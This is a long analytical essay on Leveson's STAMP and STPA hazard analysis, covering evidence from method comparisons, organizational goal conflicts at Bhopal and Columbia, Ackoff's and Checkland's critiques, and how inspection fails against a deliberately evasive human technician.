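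Leveson's statement that *any* controller needs a model is harder to defend. The circuit that runs through an access door cuts the power when the door opens, without representing anything. Saying that the circuit has a model would not help an analyst find out how it might go wrong. It is more useful to examine what its designers believed. At Moerdijk, for instance, the designers of the relief devices had assumed that the reaction would raise the pressure more slowly than it did. Leveson does include designers among those whose models can be wrong, so this objection changes her wording more than her method.

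A safety margin can replace some of the detail in a controller's model, so a more detailed model does not always make the controller safer. In the earlier pressure example, a computer that waits until 8.5 bar to open the relief valve needs a model that includes whether the pressure is rising by 0.5 or 1 bar a minute, but one that opens it at 7 bar does not. However, the wider margin means that the plant has to run at a lower pressure.

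### Feedback that can be wrong

Leveson repeats the principle from systems theory that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". She expects this channel to be imperfect. The designers may have provided no feedback about something important, the signal may get lost or arrive too late, or the instrument may be inaccurate.

Engineers have remedies for each of these. If a gauge's errors are random and independent, with a typical size of 0.2 bar, the average of four readings has a typical error of 0.1 bar. Averaging does not help with a gauge that always reads 0.2 bar too low, but a second gauge of a different design may reveal the problem. If engineers know how late a signal can be, they can allow for the delay, as in the calculation for the relief valve. If operators cannot see a valve's position, engineers can install a sensor that detects it.

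All of these remedies treat the error as a property of the equipment or its design. Equipment has no motive to mislead an operator, even when a gauge reads low and keeps the operator from opening the relief valve, or when an open valve appears closed, as at Three Mile Island. But the upward feedback in Leveson's control structure also includes a company's reports to its regulator, and a company may benefit from what its reports leave out.

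## STPA: the hazard analysis built on STAMP, and how it has performed

STPA is a procedure for finding problems in a system before they cause an accident. At Three Mile Island, for example, someone studying the control room beforehand could have noticed that the relief valve's indicator light did not show whether the valve was open. Leveson and Thomas set out STPA's four steps in their handbook. Analysts can start when a design is little more than an idea and repeat the steps as it becomes more detailed.

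*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) describes a system that controls train doors. A computer receives signals about the state of a door, the position of the train and any emergency, then commands a motor to open or close the door.

### Losses, hazards and the control structure

In the first step, the people with a stake in the system list the losses they want to avoid. Here the loss is the death or injury of a passenger. The analysts then list the hazards that could lead to it:

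- **H1:** The doors are open while the train is moving, or while it is stopped away from a platform and there is no emergency.
- **H2:** The doors close while someone is in the doorway.
- **H3:** Passengers cannot get out in an emergency.

Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention individual components. An analyst who begins with "the door motor fails" may never consider a motor that works perfectly but opens the door at the wrong time. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, such as "the doors must not close while someone is in the doorway".

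In the second step, the analysts draw the control structure. They put each controller above whatever it controls, with commands on arrows pointing down and feedback on arrows pointing up. A downward arrow means only that a controller can send a command, not that anything will obey it. The analysts also write down what each controller is responsible for, what information it needs, and where that information comes from. The door computer must not close the doors on anyone, so it needs information about whether the doorway is clear. If its only sensor measures the position of the door, it lacks that information, and the analysts have already found a flaw.

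### Four ways for a command to be unsafe

In the third step, the analysts check each command for *unsafe control actions*, meaning a command, or the lack of one, that would lead to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. There are four types, and the last applies only to commands that continue for some time. Suppose the doors stay open while the computer sends an "open" signal and close when the signal stops.

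| Type | Example for the "open" command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The train has stopped with a fire on board, and the computer does not send "open" | H3 |
| Provided | The computer sends "open" while the train is traveling between stations | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The computer sends "open" just before the train comes to rest at a platform | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The computer stops sending "open" while a passenger is still in the doorway | H2 |

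Analysts have to state the context because engineers would leave out any command that was unsafe in every context. The context also has to be the real state of the train. "The computer sends 'open' while the train is moving" is an unsafe control action. A faulty speed reading that makes the train appear to have stopped is one possible cause, so analysts record it in the fourth step.

Analysts list an unsafe control action even if the design already includes a safeguard against it, since the safeguard might not work. They then turn each unsafe action into a rule for the controller. For example, the last row of the table becomes "the computer must keep sending 'open' while anyone is in the doorway".

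### From an unsafe command to its causes

In the fourth step, the analysts look for *loss scenarios*, which explain how the hazards could occur. They ask why a controller might issue an unsafe command, and how a hazard could occur even if the controller issued the right one.

Take the passenger in the doorway. The computer might stop sending "open" for several reasons:

- It loses power.
- Its program ends the signal after 20 seconds, whatever is in the doorway.
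- A light beam across the doorway passes over the head of a small child, so the computer's process model shows the doorway as clear.
- The driver orders the doors to close.

Even if the computer keeps sending "open", the doors might close because a wire has broken or the motor is too weak to hold them. A search for broken parts would find the power loss and the broken wire, but it could easily miss the timer and the badly placed beam, because both work as their designers intended. The designers can change the program and add a lower beam before anyone builds the train.

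### The fertilizer plant

The process industry usually uses the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team works through a plant's design and asks what would happen if a flow, pressure or other quantity deviated from its intended value. Leveson considers HAZOP very powerful, partly because it covers deviations as well as failures.

Leveson regards a 2022 study by Faisal Jamal, Kamran Arif, Arooba Arooj and John Thomas as the most scientific comparison of STPA and HAZOP. It examined the section of a fertilizer plant that removes carbon dioxide. Before the plant started up, a HAZOP team led by facilitators with decades of experience had analyzed this section and produced 436 actions. A hydrogen fire later occurred, partly because of a design flaw the team had missed. The design did not require a valve to cut off the seal gas supply when a reactor called the methanator shut down automatically.

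A separate team of experts then analyzed the same section with STPA. They did not know about the fire, and they could use only information available before the plant began operating. The team was less than half the size of the HAZOP team, had less than half the time, and was less familiar with the plant.

Both teams found ordinary physical problems, such as blocked valves. Only the STPA team anticipated the causes of the fire and the corrections that followed it. According to Leveson, the HAZOP team had also given too little attention to missing logic in the automation, missing feedback, and unchecked assumptions about operators. One example was an automatic shutdown that worked in every case but one, an exception that could confuse the operators. Another was a situation that would trigger an automatic shutdown downstream and lead an operator to open a valve.

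The result is impressive, but the choice of plant favored STPA. The researchers compared the methods on a plant where the HAZOP team had already missed an important flaw, so the STPA team could not do worse on that flaw. The comparison also leaves out any fires that the 436 actions prevented. A fairer comparison would use several plants, chosen without regard to what the HAZOP teams had missed, and count the flaws that each method found. Leveson also gives no total for the STPA team's recommendations, so it is hard to tell how many were unnecessary.

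### Experiments with fault trees and failure mode analysis

In their 2018 handbook, Leveson and Thomas make the much broader claim that, in all the evaluations, STPA found every scenario that the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. Other researchers' results are more mixed.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner compared STPA with fault trees and with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which analysts ask how each component could fail and what would follow. They divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven. Each group used all three methods, one on the train doors, one on a car's anti-lock brakes, and one on an airliner's collision avoidance system. The students had two hours of training in each method and up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software.

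| Method | Average share of the requirements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |

The students found the most requirements with STPA, but it took them the longest. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner therefore call it less efficient, although the students found slightly more requirements per minute with STPA than with FMEA. The students rated the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

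The shares in the table add up to 100 percent. They would add up to more if the methods had found some of the same requirements and the researchers had counted each shared requirement only once in the total. So either the methods found no requirements in common, in which case the students using STPA missed everything the others found, or the researchers counted duplicates separately. Either way, the figures do not support the claim that STPA finds everything the older methods find. The experiment was also small, with three group reports for each method, and the researchers counted the requirements without ranking them by importance.

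Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, found neither method clearly better when they applied both to a collision avoidance system for cars. The two methods found nearly all the same types of hazard, but FMEA revealed more component failures, and STPA revealed more software errors and unsafe interactions. These differences are roughly what one would expect from how the methods work, and they are a reason to use both.

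### The aviation regulators' evaluation

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes the largest evaluation of STPA by regulators, a project sponsored by the FAA. About 20 FAA specialists took part, along with experts from the European and Brazilian aviation authorities, NASA, and the United Nations' International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). They learned STPA and applied it to real systems that had passed the standard safety assessments. They found out only afterward what had gone wrong with those systems in service. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the participants discovered real flaws that professional teams had overlooked.

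More than two-thirds of respondents to the final survey agreed on every question. All participants said STPA offers a stronger way to identify critical assumptions about people and automation. Most believed it would catch the problems behind the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019 more reliably than current methods. That opinion is weak evidence, because they already knew what had caused the crashes. The project did not try STPA on a full certification, and the agencies did not take official positions. However, ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024) includes guidance on using STPA.

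Thomas and Van Houdt also describe a case at Rolls-Royce that is more persuasive than the survey. In 2014, analysts applied STPA to an aircraft engine control system that had already passed its safety reviews and flown in tests for two years. They found a potentially catastrophic flaw and 30 additional causes of unsafe behavior, and the company had to make several late design changes. Meanwhile, manufacturers developed similar control systems for other aircraft without STPA, and the FAA approved them. Such systems later shut down both engines unexpectedly, twice. Thomas and Van Houdt say that the shutdowns happened exactly as the analysts had predicted using STPA, and that the changes made after the second one matched the analysts' recommendations.

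Because the analysis came years before the shutdowns, the analysts could not have tailored it to fit them. It would still be useful to know how many of the other scenarios ever occurred, and to have someone else judge how closely the predictions matched. Thomas wrote the handbook with Leveson and co-wrote the FAA evaluation and the fertilizer study. He is also first author of a 2021 evaluation at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, listed on the MIT website, which had similarly favorable findings. It makes sense for experts in a method to help test it, since beginners might use it badly, but people who believe in a method may also be more inclined to publish the cases where it worked.

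### Effort, analysts and completeness

STPA can take a lot of effort because a large system can have hundreds of commands, each of which may be unsafe in several contexts and for several reasons. One participant in the FAA project listed "the staffing requirements to do a good STPA" as a main lesson. Leveson and Thomas reply that STPA costs less overall, partly because engineers can use it early and avoid expensive redesign. The fertilizer plant analysis supports them, since a small team finished it quickly, and the Stuttgart students may have been slow because they were beginners. But those comparisons leave out the time and training needed to become an expert. Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team should include a qualified facilitator, and that qualifying typically takes years of experience leading large, successful STPA projects. In her 2026 article, Leveson says that cost comparisons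 with HAZOP are still needed.

In STPA, analysts choose the system's boundary, draw the control structure and think of the contexts, so two teams may get different results. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read, Hulme and colleagues) compared four methods with a benchmark analysis and found that STPA had the highest hit rate and the second-lowest rate of false alarms. But each method had only one analyst, and STPA may simply have had the best one. Other researchers tested whether analysts get the same results when they repeat an analysis, and found only weak to moderate reliability for STPA and two other systems-based methods.

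One reply is that the steps overlap, so analysts may catch a mistake from one step in another. For example, if they mistakenly draw a command as feedback, they will ask in the fourth step, rather than the third, what happens when it is missing. Thomas and Van Houdt add that practitioners with standard training consistently found the flaws in the engine control system.

HAZOP also depends on skilled people, so this criticism applies to both methods, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. Leveson discounts many earlier comparisons with HAZOP because the STPA teams were inexperienced. She may well be right, but if supporters attribute every poor result to the team, no result can count against the method. In future comparisons, researchers could avoid this problem by agreeing on who is qualified before the analysis begins.

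Leveson and Thomas call the four types of unsafe control action "provably complete". This seems right in a limited sense, because a controller either gives a command or does not, and if the command itself is appropriate, only its timing or duration can be wrong. A command of the wrong size or in the wrong direction, such as opening the doors on the wrong side of the train, belongs to the second type.

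But even with a complete list of types, analysts can miss contexts. Suppose they consider whether the train is moving, whether it is at a platform, and whether there is an emergency. Sending "open" is hazardous in five of the eight combinations, and not sending it is hazardous in four. Working through the combinations makes it easy to see that both are hazardous when there is an emergency on a moving train. No rule for the doors alone can make the train safe in that case, so something has to stop it first. The analysts could still overlook whether someone is in the doorway, because the four types don't include a list of conditions to check.

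The control structure has gaps too. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually show which parts are physically close together or how a fire might spread. Analysts could therefore overlook a danger like the one that destroyed the Concorde, where the tires and fuel tanks were close together but exchanged no commands. Supporters can fairly reply that no other method guarantees completeness either, since a fault tree contains only the causes that somebody thought of. That is a good reason to prefer STPA if it finds more, but not to abandon other methods. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission described STPA as a suitable complement to their existing work.

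### Whether it prevents accidents

None of these comparisons measured accident rates. Finding more scenarios helps only if some of them are likely enough to matter and somebody acts on them. A long list may do harm if engineers spend their time on unlikely scenarios and neglect a common one.

According to the summary of a 2026 paper by Leveson on the MIT website, a safety approach based on systems theory is used in aviation and other industries to reduce accident rates significantly. But airline travel had been getting safer for decades before STPA existed, and aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved, so it is hard to tell how much any one method has contributed.

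Testing directly whether STPA prevents accidents would be hard because serious accidents are so rare. If ordinary aircraft had one serious accident per million flights and STPA halved that rate, ten million flights in each group would produce, on average, ten accidents among ordinary aircraft and five among STPA aircraft. But even if STPA made no difference, five or fewer of fifteen accidents would fall in the STPA group about 15 percent of the time. Researchers could get an answer sooner by counting serious design flaws found in service, which are more common than crashes.

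Such a count would depend on companies reporting what they find, and participants in the FAA project doubted that companies would. A company that discovers new hazards with STPA has little reason to tell its regulator, because that could delay certification and invite closer scrutiny.

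## How STAMP treats people and organizations that have goals

STAMP treats people and organizations as controllers with goals, although control theory developed largely around machines, which have no interests of their own. A company that keeps a newly discovered hazard from its regulator, for example, is protecting its own interest. In STAMP, a controller must have a goal, and everyone in the middle of Leveson's hierarchy is both a controller and under somebody else's control. A plant manager controls the operators but answers to the company's directors, who answer to a regulator.

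The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel wrote that engineers design systems to make their users respond like automata. Leveson, impatient with the suggestion that engineers overlook people's goals, replied in 2020 that engineers who wanted automata would replace the users with computers. Many designs rely on operators to notice and correct errors in the machinery.

### Three kinds of goal

The word "goal" can mean three things here. A *set point* is a value that a device maintains, such as 20°C on a thermostat. An *assigned goal* is a task that somebody gives to a person or a program, such as restarting a reactor by Friday, usually with some choice about how to do it. A component has a *goal of its own* when it chooses actions to get something it wants, which may differ from what its controller wants. For example, a manager may want a bonus, and a company wants a profit.

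These goals cause different problems. If a set point is wrong, somebody can change it. If an operator misunderstands an assigned goal, a clearer instruction may help. But a manager who understands a safety constraint may still break it to earn a bonus, which a clearer instruction would not prevent.

People at one level often pursue their own goals by assigning goals to the level below. A company that wants more profit gives the plant manager a production target, and the manager gives the operators a deadline. An operator who skips a check to meet that deadline may gain nothing personally, so an investigator who looks only at the operator's motives would miss why the operator was hurrying.

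### Goals as context and pressure

Leveson's texts mostly treat people's own goals as part of the context in which they make decisions. In the 2004 paper, she tells investigators to examine this context, and the influences that shape behavior, wherever a person or organization appears in a control loop. She wants them to find out why an unsafe decision seemed reasonable to the person who made it.

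Departing from instructions is often reasonable, at least locally. Studies of nuclear plant operators repeatedly found that they modified their instructions, which looked quite rational given their workload and deadlines. Workers who want to put pressure on their managers without striking sometimes "work to rule", following every instruction exactly, and production can break down as a result. Managers therefore depend on people to use their own judgment about the rules, so it makes little sense to count every departure as an error.

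Dulac and colleagues reject the view, which they find in research on high reliability organizations, that everyone in an organization can agree on how to rank safety and performance. Most organizations exist to do something other than stay safe, and their other goals can conflict with safety. Employees may believe they need to behave in a certain way to get promoted, and a contractor may hesitate to give a customer bad news for fear of losing the contract.

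Dulac and colleagues give a peacetime aircraft carrier as an example of an organization without much conflict, because its main purpose is to launch and land aircraft safely for training. In a war, speed matters too. They found no statistics comparing accident rates in peace and war, and mention only two incidents, including the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner. Two incidents are weak evidence about rates, but it is plausible that the same crew will take more risks when canceling a flight could lose a battle.

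Leveson seems to suggest the opposite in her 2020 paper, where she denies that preventing accidents has to reduce productivity. She argues that accidents are very expensive and that operators who don't have to worry about causing a tragedy can concentrate on working efficiently.

Safety can be profitable for a company but not for its managers, because the people who save money by taking a risk may not be the ones who pay for the accident. Suppose a plant can save 1 million euros a year by cutting maintenance, which adds a 1 percent chance each year of an accident costing 500 million. The expected cost of the accident is 5 million euros a year, so the cut is a bad deal for the company. But if the plant manager gets a tenth of the savings as a bonus and leaves after three years, the manager has a 97 percent chance of collecting 300,000 euros and leaving before the cut causes an accident.

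### Migration toward the boundary

Goals also change a system gradually. Rasmussen pictured everyday work as moving within a space that has several boundaries. Managers push the work away from bankruptcy, and staff push it away from exhaustion. Both pushes tend to move it toward the boundary of safe behavior. People feel high costs and tiredness every day, but they may not know where the safety boundary is until they have crossed it. Leveson (2004) adds in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that operators sometimes have to cross it, because a plant changes over time and they have no other way to find its current limits.

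A manager may make a system unsafe without noticing. Suppose technicians service a valve every 30 days, and the valve starts to stick if they leave it for more than 60. To save money, the manager lengthens the interval by 10 percent after every three months without trouble. After seven increases the interval is 58 days, and after the eighth it is 64. The plant needs the valve only during a pressure surge, which has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in any year, so there is an 81 percent chance of no surge in the next two years. During that time the manager sees lower costs and no trouble, just as before the interval passed 60 days.

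Leveson's main example is the pesticide plant at Bhopal, India, which Union Carbide ran through an Indian subsidiary. In December 1984 the plant released methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, and killed thousands of people. In the preceding years, under financial and political pressure, the companies had shut off the refrigeration, postponed maintenance, reduced the workforce and changed the rules for replacing workers between shifts. Each change saved some money, and nobody decided to make the plant dangerous, but together the changes meant that almost any small error could cause a disaster.

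In the error Leveson describes, a worker left out a metal disk that should have stopped water from getting past while some pipes were being washed. She says Union Carbide and the Indian government blamed the accident on this mistake, but she considers the worker a minor and somewhat irrelevant figure. She writes that something else would have set off an accident if the disk had been in place.

This cannot be tested, but it is plausible. A similar leak had occurred the year before without such terrible consequences, so triggers were evidently not rare. Union Carbide has since maintained that an employee let the water in deliberately. Even if that were true, the missing refrigeration would still matter, since a colder tank would have given people more time to respond. The slow-erosion explanation therefore does not depend on how the water got in.

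### How predictable adaptation is

The 2004 paper concludes from Rasmussen's work that the way people and organizations adapt should be predictable and perhaps controllable. They adapt by searching for better ways to reach their goals, so adaptation is "an optimization process depending on search strategies" rather than a random process.

The conclusion holds best for the direction of change. Anyone who knows that the manager in the valve example wants to save money can predict that the service interval will get longer. This is useful because an auditor can check the interval long before a valve sticks. To predict how far and how fast the interval will change, the auditor would have to know what the manager is trying to achieve, which options the manager can see, and what each one costs.

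People and organizations also adapt to the controls themselves. If the company fixes the service interval at 30 days, the manager may save the same money by giving the technicians half as much time for each service. The past record of service intervals would not reveal this. A worn pump, by contrast, has no goal that would lead it to leak in another way after an engineer replaces its seal. Leveson is right that an adapting component is in one respect easier to anticipate than a random failure, because someone who understands its goal can work out how it will adapt next. But an engineer has to work this out again after closing off each shortcut.

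### Schedule pressure and the loss of Columbia

In February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. NASA had known for about two decades that the tank shed foam, but had not fully understood or fixed the problem. Dulac and colleagues describe a mission manager who saw foam only as a maintenance issue.

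They connect the accident to pressure on NASA to justify the cost of the shuttle. More flights made funding easier to get but left less time for maintenance and testing. Contractors took over work from NASA staff and had, in the words of one of their sources, "dual loyalties". Before the accident, while management was saying that safety came first, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to the launch of Node 2, a part of the International Space Station.

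Managers assigned the schedule as a goal to the people preparing the shuttle. The managers wanted to keep the program alive and were under pressure from the White House budget office and Congress. In STAMP terms, the levels that were supposed to enforce the safety constraints also issued commands that made those constraints harder to obey.

Dulac and colleagues represent this with *system dynamics*, a method Jay Forrester created at MIT in the 1950s for drawing and simulating feedback loops. In one loop, pressure to perform leads to more launches, successful launches raise expectations, and higher expectations increase the pressure. Elsewhere in the model, budget cuts and performance pressure lower the priority of safety, so people put less effort into it. Fixing problems makes people complacent, which reduces the effort further. Safety work also delays launches, which gives managers another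 reason to cut it. An accident usually takes a while to happen, so the cuts appear harmless at first.

The simplified diagram that was published shows only which influences raise or lower others. It can explain how a well-intentioned program might become dangerous, but not how much each influence contributed. The account of the budget pressure also relies partly on a personal communication, so it is better as an explanation of the mechanism than as proof of what caused this accident.

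### Remedies

Leveson and her colleagues suggest several ways to deal with such pressures:

- An organization that lets lower levels decide how to meet an objective should say explicitly what it values and how to weigh conflicting aims. It should also check what the resulting decisions do to those values.
- Managers should identify the boundaries of safe behavior, tell people where they are, and let them practice coping near them. Designers should make errors visible and reversible before anyone crosses a boundary.
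- Higher levels need feedback that survives reorganization. In Walkerton, Ontario, contaminated drinking water made 2,400 people ill and killed seven. Earlier, the authorities had eliminated a government testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that replaced it did not have to report contamination to the responsible ministries.
- Somebody should counteract the pressure itself. Dulac and colleagues propose standards enforced from outside, so that managers cannot shrink the safety program whenever money or time runs short.

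The first three mainly help people who would act safely if they knew how. The proposal for outside standards also constrains people who would prefer not to act safely, and incentives can do the same. Eriksson (2004), in *On the Usefulness of the Ackoff–Gharajedaghi Model of System Types*, studied a malfunctioning business and concluded that designers of a business should align the goals of its parts and give those parts clear incentives.

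Another remedy is to limit who may waive a constraint. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, including those with a backup. At any time, over 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with problems that were not fully resolved. Some waivers are unavoidable, because an organization that put safety before everything else would never launch anything. But if the manager responsible for the schedule can grant waivers, that manager will weigh each constraint against the delay it would cause. The board that investigated the Columbia accident wanted an independent technical authority, which NASA later set up, to decide on all waivers to technical requirements.

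### Ackoff on systems whose parts have purposes

Some systems theorists would say that a theory of organizations should start with the purposes of the people in them, rather than add these remedies later. The American organizational theorist Russell Ackoff is the most relevant of them, because Dulac and colleagues cite him for the idea that a system's properties depend on how its parts fit together, but they do not use his classification of systems by purpose.

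In *Towards a System of Systems Concepts*, Ackoff (1971) calls a heating system with a thermostat *state-maintaining* because it can react to a given event in only one way. A computer that plays both checkers and tic-tac-toe is *purposive* because it chooses its moves while someone else chooses the game. A *purposeful* system, such as a human being, can choose its ends as well as its means.

These types nearly match set points, assigned goals and goals of one's own, but being purposeful is not quite the same as having goals of one's own. Ackoff shows that one could build a purposeful system from two simple goal-seeking devices and a third that picks between them at random. Such a machine would not try to get around anyone's rules. A company that could only pursue profit would not be purposeful in his sense, but it could still give a regulator plenty of trouble. Safety depends more on whether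 a component's aim can conflict with its controller's than on whether the component chose that aim.

Ackoff later classified systems by whether the whole and its parts have purposes. He and Jamshid Gharajedaghi also described this scheme in *Reflections on Systems and Their Models* (1996). The table follows the version in *Re-Creating the Corporation* (Ackoff, 1999).

| Type of system | Do the parts have purposes? | Does the whole have purposes? | Example |
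|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | No | No | A clock |
| Animated | No | Yes | An animal |
| Social | Yes | Yes | A corporation |
| Ecological | Yes | No | The planet Earth |

Ackoff mainly complains that managers treat a corporation like an animal, with themselves as the brain and everyone else as organs that do what the brain tells them. He asks the reader to imagine a thermostat with a mind of its own that ignores any temperature it does not like. He grants that the animal model works fairly well for autocratic organizations, where the parts have little freedom to pursue their own purposes. It works less well as employees become better educated and understand their jobs better than their managers do.

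A Mexican government program of the 1970s shows how such a model can fail. Poor farmers could sell their crops only to the local political boss, who paid very little. The government opened buying stations that offered a higher, guaranteed price for crops of adequate quality. It asked the local bosses to suggest attendants for the stations and usually appointed the people they suggested. The attendants then rejected the farmers' crops as substandard, so the farmers had to sell to the boss for even less than before. The boss took the same crops to the station, collected the guaranteed price, and rewarded the attendant.

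STPA could find part of this problem. "The attendant rejects crops that meet the standard" is an unsafe control action if the analyst counts farmers' lost income as a loss. But the analyst might first suspect that the attendant judges quality badly or has a faulty scale, and recommend training and a better scale. Neither would have helped, because the attendants presumably knew that the crops were good. The analyst would have to ask who gained from a rejection and who had chosen the attendant. STPA allows these questions, but its four types of unsafe control action do not prompt them.

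Ackoff also doubts that more information will settle conflicts inside an organization. More information helps when people have misunderstood one another, but it can make matters worse when they want different things or compete for scarce resources. Enemies in a war, for example, do more damage the more they know about each other. This is a reason for caution about STAMP, which relies heavily on feedback. Ackoff also names Forrester, whose method Dulac and colleagues use for Columbia, as someone who modeled social systems as if they were organisms or machines.

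Leveson does not answer Ackoff directly in these works, but we can infer her likely reply from them. Dulac and colleagues write that "control" includes policies, shared values and the rest of an organization's culture, and does not mean a strict military chain of command. They add that managers can influence behavior by changing the context in which people decide. Ackoff similarly wants managers to manage the interactions among their subordinates instead of the subordinates' actions. The Columbia model also includes expectations, complacency and the pressure to perform, which a mechanical system such as a clock does not have.

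The reply answers the objection that STAMP treats employees as organs, but it stretches an already broad idea of control to cover even the democratic companies that Ackoff recommends. The critic Graham Berrisford suggests a more modest way to combine the two views. In *Ackoff's ideas* (2017), he objects that nearly every institution is both purposive and purposeful, since the aims of both outsiders and insiders shape it. A STAMP diagram describes fairly well what outsiders and managers want each part to do, and an analyst can then add what each part wants for itself.

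At least one of Ackoff's proposals would be a useful addition to Leveson's remedies. In his ideal company, units buy and sell freely, and a higher authority that overrides one of their decisions must compensate the unit for the income it loses. Applied to safety, this rule would mean that a plant manager who reported a hazard and had to stop production would not lose a bonus over it, and so would have less reason to hide the hazard. The company would still have to avoid compensating managers for hazards they had created through neglect.

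### When people dispute the goal

Checkland, from whom Leveson took the idea of a hierarchy of constraints, raised a different difficulty. He began a long research program at Lancaster University by applying systems engineering to untidy management problems, and he reports that the method failed. In a 1985 article, *From Optimizing to Learning*, he describes the "hard" tradition of systems thinking as based on goal seeking. An engineer in this tradition needs to know what the system is for, but people in many organizations disagree about this.

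Peter Checkland saw the problem while working as a consultant on Concorde. According to Vanguard's *Peter Checkland*, a consultancy's account of his ideas, he began as a systems engineer would, by asking what the system was and what its objectives were. He thought of Concorde only as an engineering project. But it was also a political agreement between Britain and France and a commercial gamble, and people who saw it in those ways could judge the same decision quite differently.

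Checkland's alternative, *soft systems methodology*, does not begin with an agreed goal. According to BetterEvaluation's *Soft systems methodology*, the people involved investigate the situation, including its politics, and build several models of activities that might be worthwhile. They use the models to debate which changes would be both desirable and culturally feasible. They also look for accommodations between conflicting interests, which are arrangements people can live with while they continue to disagree.

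Leveson could reply that STAMP needs much less agreement than Checkland feared, though this too is an inference. People with a stake in a system start by listing the losses they want to avoid, which they can do without agreeing on what the system is for. The owner of a chemical plant may want profit, the workers wages and the neighbors quiet, but none of them wants an explosion. They can therefore all support a constraint against explosions, even if they could not agree on any production target.

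This reply is strong when applied to the list of losses, but the disagreement returns when people must decide what to give up to enforce a constraint. The owner and the neighbors may both want to prevent a toxic release but disagree about whether to close the plant for a month to test a new catalyst. Dulac and colleagues acknowledge that engineers cannot settle how much risk is acceptable. They borrow a term from Alvin Weinberg, a former head of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, who called such questions "trans-scientific" because they involve ethics and politics as well as science.

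Checkland's method could be useful here alongside STPA. Reisman and Oral (2005), in *Soft Systems Methodology*, criticize the method's supporters for treating soft and traditional systems thinking as mutually exclusive. People could use a debate like Checkland's to decide which losses and costs they will accept, then use STPA to find out how the plant could exceed them.

People in such a debate may not be free to state their goals. Operators may keep quiet about a dangerous shortcut if the manager who rewards it is in the room. The systems researcher Gerald Midgley reports that later critics found unjust power relationships built into the situations where people use soft methods. One remedy he lists is to give people with less power a separate, confidential place to talk.

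## What changes when a controlled component works against its controller

An operator who keeps quiet about a dangerous shortcut leaves a gap in the manager's feedback. The operator could also sign for a check that never took place, or learn when the manager walks around the plant and take the shortcut at other times. A worn valve can do neither of these things, and engineers developed control theory largely for components like valves. Some of its familiar results assume that a component does not work against its controller, which may not be true of people.

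### The assumption

In the notation of the safe set, a controller chooses commands *u* to keep the state *x* within limits despite a disturbance *w*. Call the controller's rule for choosing commands its *strategy*. The assumption has three parts:

- **Independent disturbances:** Nobody chooses *w* in the light of the controller's strategy.
- **Innocent errors:** The feedback may differ from the true state, but nobody chooses the difference for its effect on the controller.
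- **One-way control:** The controlled process affects the controller only by sending feedback. It does not change the controller's goal, its strategy or the commands available to it.

A disturbance can still depend on a particular command. For example, cold water may crack a hot pipe, but when the pipe cracks does not depend on whether the operator is watching.

STAMP comes closest to asserting one-way control with its hierarchy, in which commands travel down and feedback travels up. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control respond, but STPA classifies this as feedback because the pilot has no authority over the people on the ground. Leveson's American example also shows lobbying as feedback, although lobbyists usually want to change the rules as well as inform the people who make them.

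The texts on safety mostly don't examine the other two parts, outside disturbances and feedback. Leveson includes outside disturbances among the things that controls must handle, but doesn't say whether someone might have chosen them. The flaws she lists in feedback (missing, late or inaccurate) describe a badly placed gauge better than a component that deliberately misreports.

Leveson drops much of the assumption for people. She expects them to adapt to the controls on them, and STPA does not assume that anyone obeys a command. In 2026 she also gives two examples of feedback from people who have a reason to distort it. At BP's Texas City refinery, every assessment of the culture found that staff were discouraged from reporting safety problems to their superiors. Engineers who assess a finished design often set out to show that the system is safe, because a major flaw would cost so much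 to fix. The report on a British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006 found this attitude in the aircraft's safety assessment.

She treats these as faults of culture and timing that an organization can correct. That may be right for Texas City and the Nimrod, but someone working against the controller will respond to the correction.

### Nine valves out of ten

Suppose a plant has ten valves, and an inspector has time to check only nine on each visit and always checks valves 1 to 9. If a single fault is equally likely to be in any valve, the inspector finds it 90 percent of the time. A technician who knows the routine and wants a fault to go unnoticed will put it in valve 10, where the inspector never finds it.

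The inspector can get back to a 90 percent chance of checking the faulty valve by drawing nine of the ten valves at random before each visit. Whichever valve the technician picks, the draw leaves it out one time in ten. This holds even if the technician knows how the draw works, as long as the result stays secret until it is too late to move the fault. No other way of choosing nine valves can guarantee more. The ten valves' chances of being checked add up to nine, so at least one valve has a chance of 90 percent or less, and the technician can pick that one.

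An inspector who tries to choose at random may still have habits. Suppose valve 10 is at the top of a ladder, so the inspector skips it on 40 percent of visits and each of the others on about 7 percent.

| Inspector's routine | Chance of finding a random fault | Chance of finding a fault placed by someone who knows the routine |
|---|---|---|
| Always leaves out valve 10 | 90% | 0% |
| Leaves out valve 10 on 40% of visits | 90% | 60% |
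| Leaves out each valve equally often | 90% | 90% |

If the plant tested the inspector by placing faults at random, all three routines would score 90 percent. The score therefore would not show how well the inspector would do against the technician.

The fixed routine has a weakness even if nobody exploits it. Suppose each valve has a 1 percent chance of developing a fault in any month, and the inspector repairs any fault the monthly check finds. After three years, valve 10 has a 30 percent chance of being faulty. So even wear depends a little on the controller's strategy, because faults accumulate in valves the inspector doesn't check. That takes years, but the technician can exploit the gap on the first day.

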